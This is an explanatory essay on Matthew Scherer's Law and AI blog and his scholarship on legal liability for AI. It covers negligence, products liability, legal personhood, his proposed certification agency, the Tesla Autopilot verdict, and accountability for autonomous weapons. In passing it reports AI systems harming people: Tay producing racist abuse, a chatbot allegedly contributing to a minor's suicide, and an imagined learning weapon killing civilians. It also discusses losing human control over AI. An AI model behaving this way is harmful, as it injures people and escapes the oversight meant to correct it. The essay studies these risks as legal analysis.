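# Matthew Scherer's Law and AI blog and early commentary on AI liability

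## The blog, its author and the legal ideas it used

Law and AI was a blog by the American lawyer Matthew (Matt) Scherer about who should be legally responsible for harm done by artificial intelligence. It was running by early February 2016, and its latest known post dates from June 2017. Scherer wrote about weapons that pick their own targets, a chatbot that learned racist language from its users, and whether a machine could own property or be sued. The posts are short and often joking. Much of their reasoning also appears, with footnotes, in two articles he published in American law reviews, one drafted before the blog's first known post and the other published after its latest known post.

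### Scherer and his readers

Scherer has a law degree from Georgetown University, where he edited *The Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*, and a master's degree in education policy, according to his Open Markets Institute staff biography, *Matt Scherer*. He worked as a judicial clerk and a county prosecutor, then moved into employment law. Around the same time he began writing and speaking about AI, "pretty much as a hobby", as he later told Kimberly Nevala, host of the podcast *Pondering AI*. While he wrote the blog, he lived in Portland, Oregon, and practised employment law at Buchanan Angeli Altschul & Sullivan.

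Scherer started his research after public warnings about AI from the technology industry figures Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak led him to the subject, according to Ariel Conn's *Is the Legal World Ready for AI?* (2016). Musk had even suggested government oversight, which Scherer found striking from a businessman in a field that usually resists it.

He later joined Littler Mendelson, a large firm that represents employers, and then the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group where he led its work on workers' rights. He is now a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, where he studies how government should respond if the AI investment boom collapses.

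Conn wrote her profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. She promised more on the subject "in coming weeks", and the institute put up the first of Scherer's posts sixteen days later. It went on to republish many of them, so he was writing for people who worried about AI and mostly had no legal training. He explained corporate law "for the uninitiated" and joked about plugging his own scholarship. His weapons series ends with a reading list that includes a Human Rights Watch report and a Pentagon directive.

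### The posts and the two articles

The first series, "Who's to Blame", had six parts on autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without specific human orders. *Who's to Blame (Part 1)*, published on 4 February 2016, began with an imagined missile strike on a hospital. Part 2, published on 10 February, discussed what makes a weapon "autonomous", and Part 3 explained why such weapons would have trouble complying with the laws of war. In *Who's to Blame (Part 4)*, on 24 February, Scherer asked who could be held responsible for violations. *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, on 2 March, covered predicting what such a weapon will do, and *Who's to Blame (Part 6)*, on 11 March, covered possible legal remedies.

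Later that month Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the messages people sent it and was producing racist abuse within a day. On 27 March, Scherer (2016) asked in *Tay the Racist Chatbot* whether the people who teach a machine to behave badly or the people who design it are to blame.

The second series, "Digital Analogues", concerned legal personhood for AI. *Digital Analogues (Intro)* first appeared in *Imaginary Papers*, an online publication of Arizona State University, before the institute ran it on 9 June 2016. Scherer published *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*, about corporations as a model, on 20 June, and *If AI Systems Can Be "Persons," What Rights Should They Have?*, which he admitted contained more questions than answers, on 20 July. He had promised further instalments on pets, wild animals, employees, children and prisoners, but there is no obvious sign that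 he posted them.

After that, there are no known posts for almost ten months. Conn called the blog "occasional" when introducing Scherer on a podcast in March 2017. Scherer returned to personhood that spring with three posts, dated 14 May, 21 May and 18 June 2017, on the law of the limited liability company (LLC). An LLC is a flexible American business entity run under a private operating agreement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, had argued that existing LLC statutes already let software run a company with no human owners. Scherer disagreed, and the web address of his first post on the subject still contains the words "don't count on it".

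The draft of Scherer's longer early work, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, is dated 30 May 2015, eight months before the first known blog post. The *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published the finished article in spring 2016, while the blog was at its busiest. Scherer quoted passages of the article in the Tay post and in the second "Digital Analogues" post, and the article cites Part 2 of the weapons series in a footnote for a definition of autonomy.

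Scherer wrote the posts before his second article, reversing the earlier order. *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018), published in volume 19 of the *Nevada Law Journal*, takes part of its title from his 2016 series and, judging by the rest of the title, also covers wild animals, as he had promised in the series. The law school's repository files it under agency law, animal law and business organizations. Bayern, who became its main target on the LLC question, described the sequence as a set of online essays "and eventually an article".

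Eight of these thirteen posts can still be read on the institute's site: Parts 1, 4, 5 and 6 of the weapons series, the Tay post and the three "Digital Analogues" pieces. The other five are known through citations and summaries. The Harvard footnote gives Part 2's title, its date and its account of autonomy as freedom from human direction, monitoring and control. Little is known of Part 3 beyond Scherer's one-sentence summary at the start of Part 4. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019), a reply to Scherer, lists the titles and dates of the three LLC posts in a footnote and quotes a sentence from the first. An opponent's footnotes are limited evidence of what Scherer argued, so the Nevada article is a better guide to his views on that dispute.

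### Four legal ideas and one robot

Suppose a family owns a robot that carries dishes between the kitchen and the table. A dinner guest stands up, and the robot drives into her and breaks her wrist. In American law, her claim for the hospital bill would fall under tort, the branch of law that compensates people for injuries outside of any contract. Most of what Scherer wrote about civilian AI concerns which tort rule should apply to a case like hers.

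Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. To win a negligence claim, the guest has to show that a person or company was careless and that the carelessness led to her injury. For example, the family might have kept using the robot after watching it bump into two earlier visitors, or the manufacturer might never have tested its sensors in a crowded room. If everyone took reasonable care and the robot hit her anyway, the claim fails and she pays for her wrist treatment herself.

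Under strict liability she would not need to show carelessness, only that the robot hurt her and that the law made a particular party, such as the family, answer for whatever the robot did. The family would owe her the money even if it had read the whole manual and supervised the machine all evening. The rule spares victims a difficult proof, but it also makes someone pay for pure accidents they may have had no way of preventing.

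Products liability is the set of rules that makes designers, makers and sellers answer for harm from defective products, often strictly. As Scherer summarized it for his readers, a company generally has to pay when a defective product it designed, built or sold hurts someone, even if the company was not negligent in any way. So the guest could sue the manufacturer, or the shop, without finding out which engineer made a mistake. She would still have to prove a defect. A wheel that came off its axle is an easy case. A robot that worked exactly as built, but had learned over six months in that house to take the corner by the table at speed, is a much harder one. (Scherer's summary is also a little broad: when the complaint is about a product's design or its warnings, many American courts ask something close to the negligence question, whether the maker acted reasonably.)

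The fourth idea, legal personhood, changes who the defendant is. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties in one's own name, at the least to sue and be sued. Humans have it, and so do corporations, which can sign contracts and own buildings. An entity can have it without being conscious. Bayern uses what he calls a "thin" conception, limited to basic legal functions such as owning property, making contracts and appearing in court. The Future of Life Institute, in a 2026 essay titled *Should AIs be people too?*, contrasts this with a "thick" version that includes political rights such as the vote.

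If the dish-carrying robot were a legal person in the thin sense, the guest could sue it, but she could collect damages from it only if it had money or insurance. Its personhood would not automatically shield the family and the manufacturer from liability. In corporations, owners get that protection from limited liability, a separate rule under which they normally lose only what they have invested. Scherer treated legal personhood and limited liability as distinct features of the modern corporation. They are easy to confuse because proposals for AI personhood tend to include both.

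### The "legal vacuum"

Scherer stated the blog's underlying claim in its first post about weapons. He wrote that legal systems had no regulations for developing and deploying AI safely, and no clear rules for assigning responsibility when an autonomous system caused harm, so many such harms might "fall into a legal and regulatory vacuum". In the example of the family's robot, no inspector had to approve it before the accident, and the guest's lawyer would find no statute or precedent about robots afterwards. Scherer began with weapons because they are built to kill people, which makes these gaps hardest to tolerate.

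In the Harvard article he made the same claim with some exceptions. A few states had passed laws on driverless cars and drones, and driverless cars could use the roads in four states and the District of Columbia. As far as he could tell, virtually no court had developed a standard for who is liable when an AI system causes damage. Legal scholars had written little on regulating AI, though he acknowledged that the related literature on robots was more developed. He held the same view a year later, when he told Conn (2017), in *Law and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, that the field was "largely a blank slate" and that the first binding rules, for autonomous vehicles, were only beginning to appear.

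"Vacuum" is a strong word for this, at least outside of war. The injured guest could have sued in 2016 for negligence or under products liability, as Scherer knew. That June he reported his impression, from conversations with other lawyers, that courts would apply the ordinary products rules to AI. He also told Conn that the law's old assumptions had worked so far. The gap was narrower, in that the law lacked rules written with AI in mind and decisions on how the old rules applied to a system whose behaviour depends partly on what it learns after it is sold.

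He thought the old rules would eventually fail because, as he told Conn, legal systems everywhere assign rights and responsibilities to people and assume that a person makes any decision that affects another person's life. That assumption no longer holds once a machine makes the decision. He did not think this mattered much yet, since people were still handing few important decisions to machines. His claim was therefore partly a forecast, and a reader can accept that forecast without agreeing that the law in 2016 had no rules that applied to AI.

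### Why he expected courts to reason by analogy

Scherer wrote in June 2016 that Congress seemed unlikely to legislate on AI liability in the near future, so the questions would probably fall to American courts. The courts would approach them as they usually do under the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. They would ask what familiar thing an AI system most resembles and apply the rule for that thing.

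In the guest's case, her lawyer might compare the robot to a faulty appliance to argue that the manufacturer is liable. The manufacturer's lawyer might compare it to a household employee whom the family failed to supervise. The judge's choice between the two comparisons could decide who pays. Scherer suggested five comparisons of his own (corporations, animals, employees, children and prisoners) as starting points, since he expected legal systems to eventually develop "unique ways" of treating AI.

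Scherer explained in the Harvard article that courts make law slowly when they do it case by case. A judge cannot announce in advance how the law will treat a new machine, because someone must first be hurt and sue. The case must then go through pleadings, the exchange of evidence and pretrial motions before any trial, and the eventual ruling does not bind courts in other states. Many of the highest state courts choose which appeals they hear, so years can pass before even one state has a settled rule, and another state may settle on a different one.

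He saw a benefit in the slowness too. If one court adopts a bad rule, others can reject or adjust it, and the law may improve by trial and error over many cases. He thought this worked well for industries that change little. The common law might be enough as long as AI advanced in small steps, but if progress sped up, judges deciding one accident at a time could not be expected to keep pace. That worry led to the Harvard article's main proposal, a government agency that would certify AI systems as safe and so change the liability rules courts apply to them.

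## Liability for machines that learn, and the agency Scherer proposed

### How a victim could end up with nobody to sue

Scherer's case for an agency starts with causation. A plaintiff in a negligence suit must show that she would have escaped injury if the defendant had behaved differently, and that the defendant's conduct was the "legal cause" of the injury, meaning that it played a big enough part to make liability fair. Scherer explained this in March 2016, after a lawyer's comment on Reddit made him realize that readers needed it. Courts came to think it unfair to blame people for what they could not have foreseen. Where a court applies that rule, a defendant who could not foresee the injury did not legally cause it and owes nothing.

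Learning systems fit this rule badly. Even someone who knows how a model of robot works cannot predict what a particular robot will do without knowing what it has learned since it left the factory. The designer does not know that and cannot control it. In the Harvard article, Scherer added that a court might treat the robot's experiences as a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier actor of liability for harm that actor helped to cause. Suppose the maker of the dish-carrying robot carelessly skipped its crowded-room tests, and the robot then spent six months in one house learning to take a corner at speed. The maker could argue that the guest broke her wrist because of what the robot learned in the house, not because of the missing tests. If the court agrees, and the family did nothing careless, the guest cannot collect damages from anyone.

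He suggested that courts might do this but cited no court that had. He also wrote on his blog that "many-to-most" American states no longer use foreseeability to decide legal causation, and instead ask whether the defendant's actions created or increased the risk of the injury. This caveat considerably weakens his suggestion, because a company selling a machine that learns behavior from its surroundings will find it hard to deny that it did so.

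The argument looks weak in the remaining states too. Designers of learning systems want them to produce surprises, as Scherer himself stressed. His example was C-Path, a cancer pathology program that found that the tissue around a breast tumour predicted the patient's outcome better than the tumour cells did. A company that sells a system designed to surprise can foresee that some of the surprises will do harm, even if it cannot foresee the particular accident. Scherer took his definition of a superseding cause from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Under that same section, careless defendants remain liable for harm that results from the risks that made their conduct careless, and crowded-room tests are meant to catch exactly the risk that a robot will speed into a guest. A court would more plausibly excuse the maker if a teenager in the house had spent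 weeks training the robot to hit people.

John Danaher, an Irish legal scholar, discussed the draft article in two posts for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He suspected that the foreseeability problem was "not particularly serious". The law already has strict liability and vicarious liability, under which one party is liable for what another does, as employers are for employees. Courts or legislatures could extend either one to fill the gap.

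Victims do face obstacles, though a machine's ability to learn may not be the main one. The legal scholar Charlotte Tschider points to contracts that limit liability, and to the distance between the companies that create AI and the harm it causes. Since January 2026 a California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the website Humanoid Liability. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so a lawyer could cite the robot's six months of learning as evidence.

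### The opposite fear

In June 2016 Scherer drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He considered strict products liability fair for technologies that behave mostly predictably. But if it also covered learning systems, he argued, companies would have to pay for behaviour they could neither predict nor control after the sale, and would respond by limiting what their products can learn. Users would then lose systems that adapt to a particular patient or household, and solutions no human would have thought of. He suggested that legal personhood for AI, with limited liability for the people behind it, might eventually be the remedy.

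The two fears can both come true only in different courts. A superseding cause defeats a strict liability claim as well as a negligence claim, since the plaintiff has to prove legal causation in both. If a court accepts that the robot's experiences broke the causal chain, the maker is not liable under either rule and has no reason to restrict learning. If the court rejects that argument, the guest may well have someone to sue. A national market could still suffer from both problems, because a company that sells in fifty states cannot predict how each court will rule. It may hold its product back for fear of the harsh courts while victims in the lenient ones go uncompensated.

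Scherer predicted that courts would apply ordinary products liability, but admitted he was relying on "anecdotal impressions". Despite this thin evidence, his forecast has done reasonably well so far. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a suit over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide, the court ruled that the app could be a product and let a design-defect claim proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The ruling leaves open what a plaintiff would have to prove about a system that changed after release.

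The word "defective" also gets little attention in the June argument. A court must still decide whether a robot that learned a bad habit was defective when it left the factory. The most likely reason to find a defect is that the maker set no limits on what the robot could learn, and in that case a rule that pushes makers to set limits works as intended. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which had republished Scherer's post ten years before, now takes this side, arguing in a summary of a model bill that strict liability gives the developers of the most advanced models a "powerful incentive" to make them safe before release.

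Liability also does not always deter companies. Volvo, Google and Mercedes have said they would accept full liability for their self-driving cars, according to Axios' *A brave new world*. But these are promises from rich firms about cars that need not learn individually on the road, so they are weak evidence of how a small company would respond to liability for a household robot that learns. Scherer's premise about control is also dated. He pictured a product that leaves its maker's control once a customer buys it, but the most widely used AI systems now run on their developers' servers, where the developers can monitor, correct or withdraw them.

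### Why AI looked hard to regulate

Scherer did not expect courts to handle this alone, and most of the Harvard article is about who else could help and what would get in their way. One obstacle is that AI has no agreed definition. Most definitions refer to human intelligence, which is itself hard to define. Those that refer to goals are little better, since on a loose reading even a stamping machine has a goal. Scherer settled for a definition he called "blissfully circular", under which AI means machines that do tasks that would require intelligence if a human did them. Danaher was not much troubled by this problem, because governments regulate "energy" and "medicine", which are also vague words. He would have the statute define AI broadly and let the regulators decide what deserves their attention.

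Both of them worried more about control. Scherer distinguished a loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, when no human can. Damages awarded afterward are a poor remedy for a general loss of control. Either kind of loss could result from a malfunction, a security breach, the speed of a computer, or bad programming, if a system pursues the goal its programmers wrote down regardless of what they meant.

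Other obstacles come from the way people build AI. Development can be discreet, since anyone with a laptop can take part, whereas a nuclear plant is large, expensive and easy for an inspector to find. It can also be diffuse, since the participants may live in different countries and belong to no common organization. On one day in April 2015, Scherer counted nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, by nine people working from at least four countries. The components may be discrete, made at different times by people who never coordinated and did not know what others would build from them. The finished system may also be opaque. A flaw in proprietary code can stay hidden even from the companies that resell it, whereas mechanics understand how a car's 30,000 or so parts work together.

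He thought these problems were manageable. Courts have long divided blame among the makers of car parts, and he expected the most advanced AI to come from large, visible companies because it would require so much money and computing power. That expectation has held up, which removes much of the worry about programmers in garages and dorm rooms, at least for the most powerful systems.

Scherer thought legislatures should decide how much risk the public should bear, because they are elected, but that they lack the expertise to write technical rules. Agencies can hire specialists, run their own investigations and act before anyone gets hurt. He acknowledged that experts in a young field are few and can earn more in industry, and that those who understand today's AI may misjudge tomorrow's. Rulemaking can also take so long that the product is obsolete before the rule is finished. He thought courts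 were good at establishing what happened in one accident but bad at judging a whole technology, because they see the cases where it did harm. Lawyers pick those cases for the likely payout, and each side hires its own expert witnesses.

### The Artificial Intelligence Development Act

Scherer's proposed statute gives each institution the job he thought it did best. The legislature would set the goals of making AI safe, secure, open to human control and aligned with human interests. It would also create an independent agency, whose board would define AI, subject to the legislature's approval, and publish the safety standards.

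A company that wanted a certificate would first test its system in a closed environment, which might mean no network connection and no robot body. It would then hand over the complete source code, a description of the hardware and software used in testing, the results, and anything else that bore on safety. Agency staff would run their own tests. They would judge the risk of physical harm, the system's goals and the means of keeping it under human control, and they could limit a certificate to particular settings. New versions would get a quicker review, perhaps modelled on the American procedure for generic drugs. (Source code would tell the staff less today. What a modern neural network does depends mostly on numbers it acquires in training, which its programmers did not write.)

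Certification would be voluntary, and the agency could not ban a system for lacking it. Tort law would give companies a reason to apply. A person harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. Companies that developed, sold or operated an uncertified system would be strictly liable, jointly and severally, so a victim could collect full damages from any one of them. Testing under the agency's rules would be exempt from strict liability. Programs already in commercial use twelve months before the Act passed would presumptively fall outside the scheme.

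Suppose a restaurant's dish-carrying robot has learned to take a corner at speed and breaks a customer's wrist, causing her $90,000 in losses. The possible defendants are the firm that wrote the navigation software, the manufacturer, the dealer and the restaurant.

If the robot is uncertified, the customer has to prove only that it hurt her and what the injury cost. She sues the manufacturer, which has the most money, and collects $90,000. The manufacturer then sues the others, and a court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the software firm, 30% to the manufacturer and 20% to the restaurant. The manufacturer recovers $45,000 from the software firm and $18,000 from the restaurant, and bears the remaining $27,000. If the software firm has gone bankrupt, the manufacturer may have to bear $72,000, but the customer keeps her full award.

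If the robot is certified, she has to prove that somebody was careless. If she shows that the software firm never checked how the robot's route learning would work around people, she wins $90,000 from the firm, and the agency must publish a report on the failure, like the ones that follow air accidents. If nobody was careless, she gets nothing. The Act provides a public fund, but only for plaintiffs who have won their case, and only when all the private companies involved in the system are insolvent. Read literally, the Act would not let her draw on the fund if the careless software firm were bankrupt but the restaurant were still in business.

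Scherer had warned that victims might go unpaid because nobody could foresee what a machine would learn, yet his own Act would leave them unpaid whenever a certified machine learned something harmful without anyone's negligence. He could reply that the agency would refuse to certify the most dangerous systems, and that companies need some reward for applying. A fund that also paid victims who could not prove negligence would be a better answer, since it would keep that reward.

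Danaher called the proposal "clever" but thought it neglected two of the problems Scherer had described so well. One is finding someone to regulate, since scattered developers who are not making a consumer product may have no reason to care about certification. Scherer's partial answer, which doesn't address code that nobody sells, is that distributors, sellers and operators are easier to find, and joint and several liability would make them wary of uncertified systems.

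Danaher's other, more fundamental objection is that the agency's staff cannot certify a system as safe if it can act in ways its own designers did not anticipate. One reply is that regulators approve drugs without knowing how each patient will react. The agency could test the limits on a robot's learning instead of predicting what it will learn, for example by checking that the robot can never exceed walking pace. This seems workable for a robot that carries dishes, but much less so for a general-purpose system whose uses nobody can list in advance.

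Learning also complicates liability after certification. If the parties disputed whether the robot still matched its certified version, a court would hold a pre-trial hearing to find when it had deviated. Defendants on one side of that point would keep their protection, and those on the other would face strict liability. Scherer seems to have had in mind a company that alters the product, and he did not settle whether learning counts as a deviation. If it does, the robot loses its certified status by doing what its designers intended, and the restaurant may be strictly liable for using it. If it does not, the certificate covers behaviour that nobody tested.

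The Act offers little protection against the largest risks, because no company could pay for a catastrophe. Scherer conceded that if AI posed such a risk, a stricter system might be necessary, in which AI, like new drugs, could not be sold before it was approved. He also listed milder alternatives, including compulsory insurance, and said he meant to start a conversation. Danaher thought the Act would "probably be better than nothing" but doubted that it would satisfy anyone who feared for human survival.

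### Driverless cars and the Tesla verdict

None of Scherer's known posts is about driverless cars, and he discussed them only in passing in the Harvard article. He thought they would inevitably reach the consumer market, and he worried that injury lawyers would focus on them because they are so visible, even if other AI systems were more dangerous. He also imagined the agency offering a fast track for a system already certified for road vehicles if its maker wanted to use it in aircraft. In a footnote, he compared his liability rule with one that the law professor David Vladeck had proposed for these cars, which treats the companies behind a vehicle as a "common enterprise". Scherer avoided the phrase because the makers of an AI system's components may have no connection with one another.

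In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida in April 2019 with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up a phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, according to ifeng Tech (2026), a Chinese site relaying a report by the electric-vehicle outlet Electrek.

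The jury held Tesla liable even though McGee's inattention came between the design and the crash. The case does not directly test the superseding-cause argument, though, because it did not concern anything the car had learned since McGee got it. A decade earlier, Bryant Walker Smith had called driver distraction "entirely foreseeable" at this level of automation in *Tesla and Liability*. He had also written that liability is rarely a simple choice between the manufacturer and the driver, and the jury divided it between Tesla and McGee. Under Scherer's rule for uncertified systems, the victims could also have collected McGee's share of the compensation from Tesla.

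Tesla's appeal was pending in July 2026. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to roughly $129 million, three times the compensation. They argued that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation, much as Scherer had argued about strict liability. His Act does not mention punitive damages, which make up most of the sum in dispute.

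### What lawmakers have done since

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This comes close to rejecting the superseding-cause argument. It is also the kind of rule that Scherer's June post warned about, so its effects in Europe may show whether manufacturers respond by restricting what their products learn. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for victims to prove causation, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, as the website AI Standard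 of Care reports.

SB 813, a 2025 California bill, also offered developers legal protection in exchange for certification. Private organizations, rather than a public agency, would have certified developers, who would then have gained protection in certain lawsuits, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The organizations would have had to verify that developers had exercised "heightened care" and plan for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. The bill did not impose strict liability on uncertified developers, so they would have risked less by forgoing certification than under Scherer's proposal. California did not enact it in 2025. In Florida, a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March 2026, ifeng Tech reports.

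Other proposals would add liability without offering a certificate in return. The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let people bring product liability claims against AI developers under federal law, including strict liability claims. Companies that deploy a system would be liable for misusing it or modifying it without permission, but they could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Scherer's rule for uncertified systems would have kept every company in the chain liable.

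The Future of Life Institute's model bill, written for states to adopt, is closer to that rule, but it covers only catastrophic harm and only the developers of the most advanced models. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. Developers could not use contracts to make other companies reimburse them.

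## Who answers for an autonomous weapon

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Scherer's "Who's to Blame" series opens with a hospital strike in an imagined 2020 war in Gaza. Companies from the United States, Israel and India have built a third version of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, which can now fire back at rocket launch sites. The day after Israel deploys it, one of its missiles hits a hospital far from any militants and kills scores of civilians. The strike causes an international outcry, but no one can agree on who is responsible.

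Armies have hit hospitals by mistake with ordinary weapons, so Scherer still had to explain what autonomy changes. In *Who's to Blame (Part 2)*, Scherer (2016) treated autonomy as the degree to which a weapon operates free from human direction, monitoring and control. Direction covers everything people specify about what the weapon will do, from its programming to battlefield orders about targets and timing. Monitoring means observing the weapon, through live video or regular reviews of its data. Control is the ability to step in while it is operating, if only to shut it down.

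A Predator drone has very little autonomy by this measure. It will not take off, choose a target or fire without human input, and its crew watches it through cameras and flies it remotely during critical stages of the mission. If the radio link fails, it circles or returns to base. Nobody steers a fire-and-forget missile after launch, but a human has already fixed the target, timing and method of attack. The missile cannot change them, so Scherer thought it raised no new problem. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without specific orders or real-time supervision.

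The US Defense Department used a slightly broader definition in a directive of 21 November 2012, which Scherer's post misdates to 2009. Under that definition, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". A weapon can meet this definition even if a human supervises it and can stop it, but Scherer would not have called such a weapon fully autonomous.

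### Can the laws of war be programmed?

If a weapon always obeyed the laws of war, it would hardly matter whether anyone was supervising it. Scherer (2016), in *Who’s to Blame (Part 3)*, doubted that anyone could build one soon. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must gain some military advantage from an attack, and must not do harm to civilians that is excessive compared with that advantage. Lawyers call these principles distinction, necessity and proportionality. (Another principle, which protects soldiers as well as civilians, forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.)

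A soldier who sees a child's well-maintained bicycle outside a building, or smells recently cooked food, may infer that civilians are nearby. Scherer thought it might be hard to program a machine to notice such small clues. This point is dated, because programmers no longer have to list the clues by hand, and current AI models can recognize a bicycle in a photograph and explain what it suggests about who lives there.

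His other point has held up better. He argued that even a machine with all the facts would have to make judgements on which people disagree. A US Air Force legal manual calls proportionality "an inherently subjective determination", and military necessity is hard to define without circularity. Distinction also requires judgement, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Someone who aims a gun at a soldier clearly does so, but Scherer asked about a spotter, a person carrying ammunition and a mechanic repairing an enemy Jeep, and whether the answers would be the same in a desert as in a city.

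He conceded that humans also find these judgements hard and sometimes break the law on purpose, which machines might be less prone to do. But courts can punish a human who commits a war crime.

### Ten deaths in Sana'a

Punishing a machine would satisfy nobody, so Scherer looked to the people in charge of it. Under command responsibility, a commander answers for subordinates' war crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to stop them. Under the protocol to the Geneva Conventions that Scherer quoted, it is enough that superiors "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a crime was coming. This standard is harder to meet than foreseeability in tort, because the officer must actually have had information pointing to the danger.

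Scherer tested the rule on an imagined battle in Sana'a, Yemen. A lieutenant who has lost several men to snipers orders an autonomous weapon to accompany a squad and strike any sniper nest it detects. It fires a rocket-propelled grenade at a house with no snipers inside and kills ten civilians. The weapon had previously been used in the Caucasus, where snipers often used houses with similar features, so it classified this house as a sniper nest. Soldiers who knew the street would have doubted that a sniper was there, because glare from a nearby glass building spoils visibility on that side at the hours when American patrols pass. Nobody had programmed the weapon to account for glare.

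The Lieutenant General had ordered fifty weapons of this model into several cities. The model had a clean record in Latin America, the Caucasus and Polynesia, and the general had given similar orders before without incident. The general had no reason from that history to expect a problem with houses in Sana'a, and was unlikely to study what each of fifty machines had learned.

The Major chose this particular machine to support the platoon, and so had the best reason to ask where it had fought before. The answer would have been reassuring, because it had fought in urban combat in the Caucasus and desert combat in the current war without breaking the law. But a list of successful missions would not have shown which features of a house the machine had come to associate with snipers.

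The Lieutenant had given the same order to other units with no trouble. Fighting in the area, the Lieutenant may well have known about the glare, but would also have needed to know that the machine ignored it and had learned to target houses like this one. Scherer asked which of the officers should have known, but did not give an answer for each one. On his facts, probably none of them should have.

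He explained the difficulty by comparing the weapon with a howitzer. A soldier who has trained on one M777 howitzer can operate any other. A learning weapon requires both "type training", which covers how the model is programmed and how it learns, and "unit familiarity", which is knowledge of what this particular machine has learned in combat. Type training could have taught the Lieutenant that such weapons pick up patterns from earlier battles, but not that this one had picked up a pattern about houses. A prosecutor would struggle to show that the Lieutenant, without unit familiarity, had enough information to expect the attack. Unit familiarity is hard to acquire because the machine collects a huge amount of data on each mission, and it may not be obvious which part will matter in a new city.

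How far this protects officers depends on how a court reads the rule, which Scherer stated in two ways in the same paragraph. He wrote that the officer must have had reason to expect the specific violation, and then that information showing a significant risk of "that type" of violation was enough. On the looser reading, type training might be enough if it included a warning that these weapons carry behavior from one war into the next. After Sana'a, any officer who read the incident report would also be on notice. The stricter reading gives officers a reason not to study a unit's history, since doing so would make them easier to convict.

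The example also depends on the machine continuing to learn in the field. If an army froze the software before each deployment and tested that version, type training could cover most of what an officer needs to know.

### Is there really a gap?

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which Scherer cited and whose diagnosis he accepted, makes a more sweeping version of his argument. Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. A machine has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime, and its commander cannot be held responsible under this doctrine, whatever the commander knew. Even a commander who foresaw an unlawful attack might be unable to prevent it, because communications had failed or the machine acted too fast. Victims would find it nearly impossible to sue in the United States, where the military and its contractors have broad immunity.

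In a 2023 article, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller drew the opposite conclusion from the same point about intent. A human soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank has not committed a war crime either. Marta Bo, replying to Heller, summarizes his view as follows: the lack of accountability is the same in both cases, and autonomous weapons create a new concern only if they widen the existing gap. Heller expects them to make fewer mistakes about targets than soldiers do.

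This is a serious problem for the Sana'a example. A sergeant who had served in the Caucasus and made the same honest mistake about the same house would probably not be guilty of a war crime, and neither would the Lieutenant. Scherer's contrast between a soldier whom courts can punish and a machine they cannot is much stronger for deliberate killings, and the Sana'a machine did not kill civilians deliberately. Some difference remains, because a military court could still punish the sergeant for carelessness.

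Bo agrees that the law already leaves many wartime deaths unpunished but does not think anyone should accept this as inevitable. Heller has asked the right question, but Bo doubts that the comparison needed to answer it is possible. Militaries lack good statistics on how often humans choose the wrong target, and a machine's accuracy on test data may not hold in new circumstances, which is roughly what goes wrong in Sana'a. Human and machine errors are also hard to separate. Bo cites a report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets, in which a source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing. If that strike kills the wrong person, it is not clear whether to count the error as human or machine.

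### The remedies Scherer weighed

Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It opposed looser rules because it expected armies to break them under pressure. Defenders of cluster munitions had often argued that armies could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armies then used them widely in populated areas. Human Rights Watch also thought that paying victims without establishing fault would not close the accountability gap, because the payments would neither punish anyone nor deter future attacks.

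Scherer called a ban the simplest solution but doubted that it would do enough. The obvious treaty to put one in was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers landmines and incendiary weapons, among others. But it contained few outright bans and had no means of verification or enforcement. He noted that campaigners founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines nine years after the convention's landmine rules took effect, which he took as a sign of how little those rules had achieved. A ban on full autonomy would also leave out partially autonomous weapons, which carry serious legal risks too.

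Scherer rejected strict liability for commanders, though he saw the appeal of a rule that would end arguments about what each officer knew. Several officers shape any mission, and it would be hard to decide fairly how far up the chain of command, or how far back in time, the blame should go. Strict liability would also mean criminal convictions for commanders, whereas in his proposal for uncertified civilian AI it meant only paying damages.

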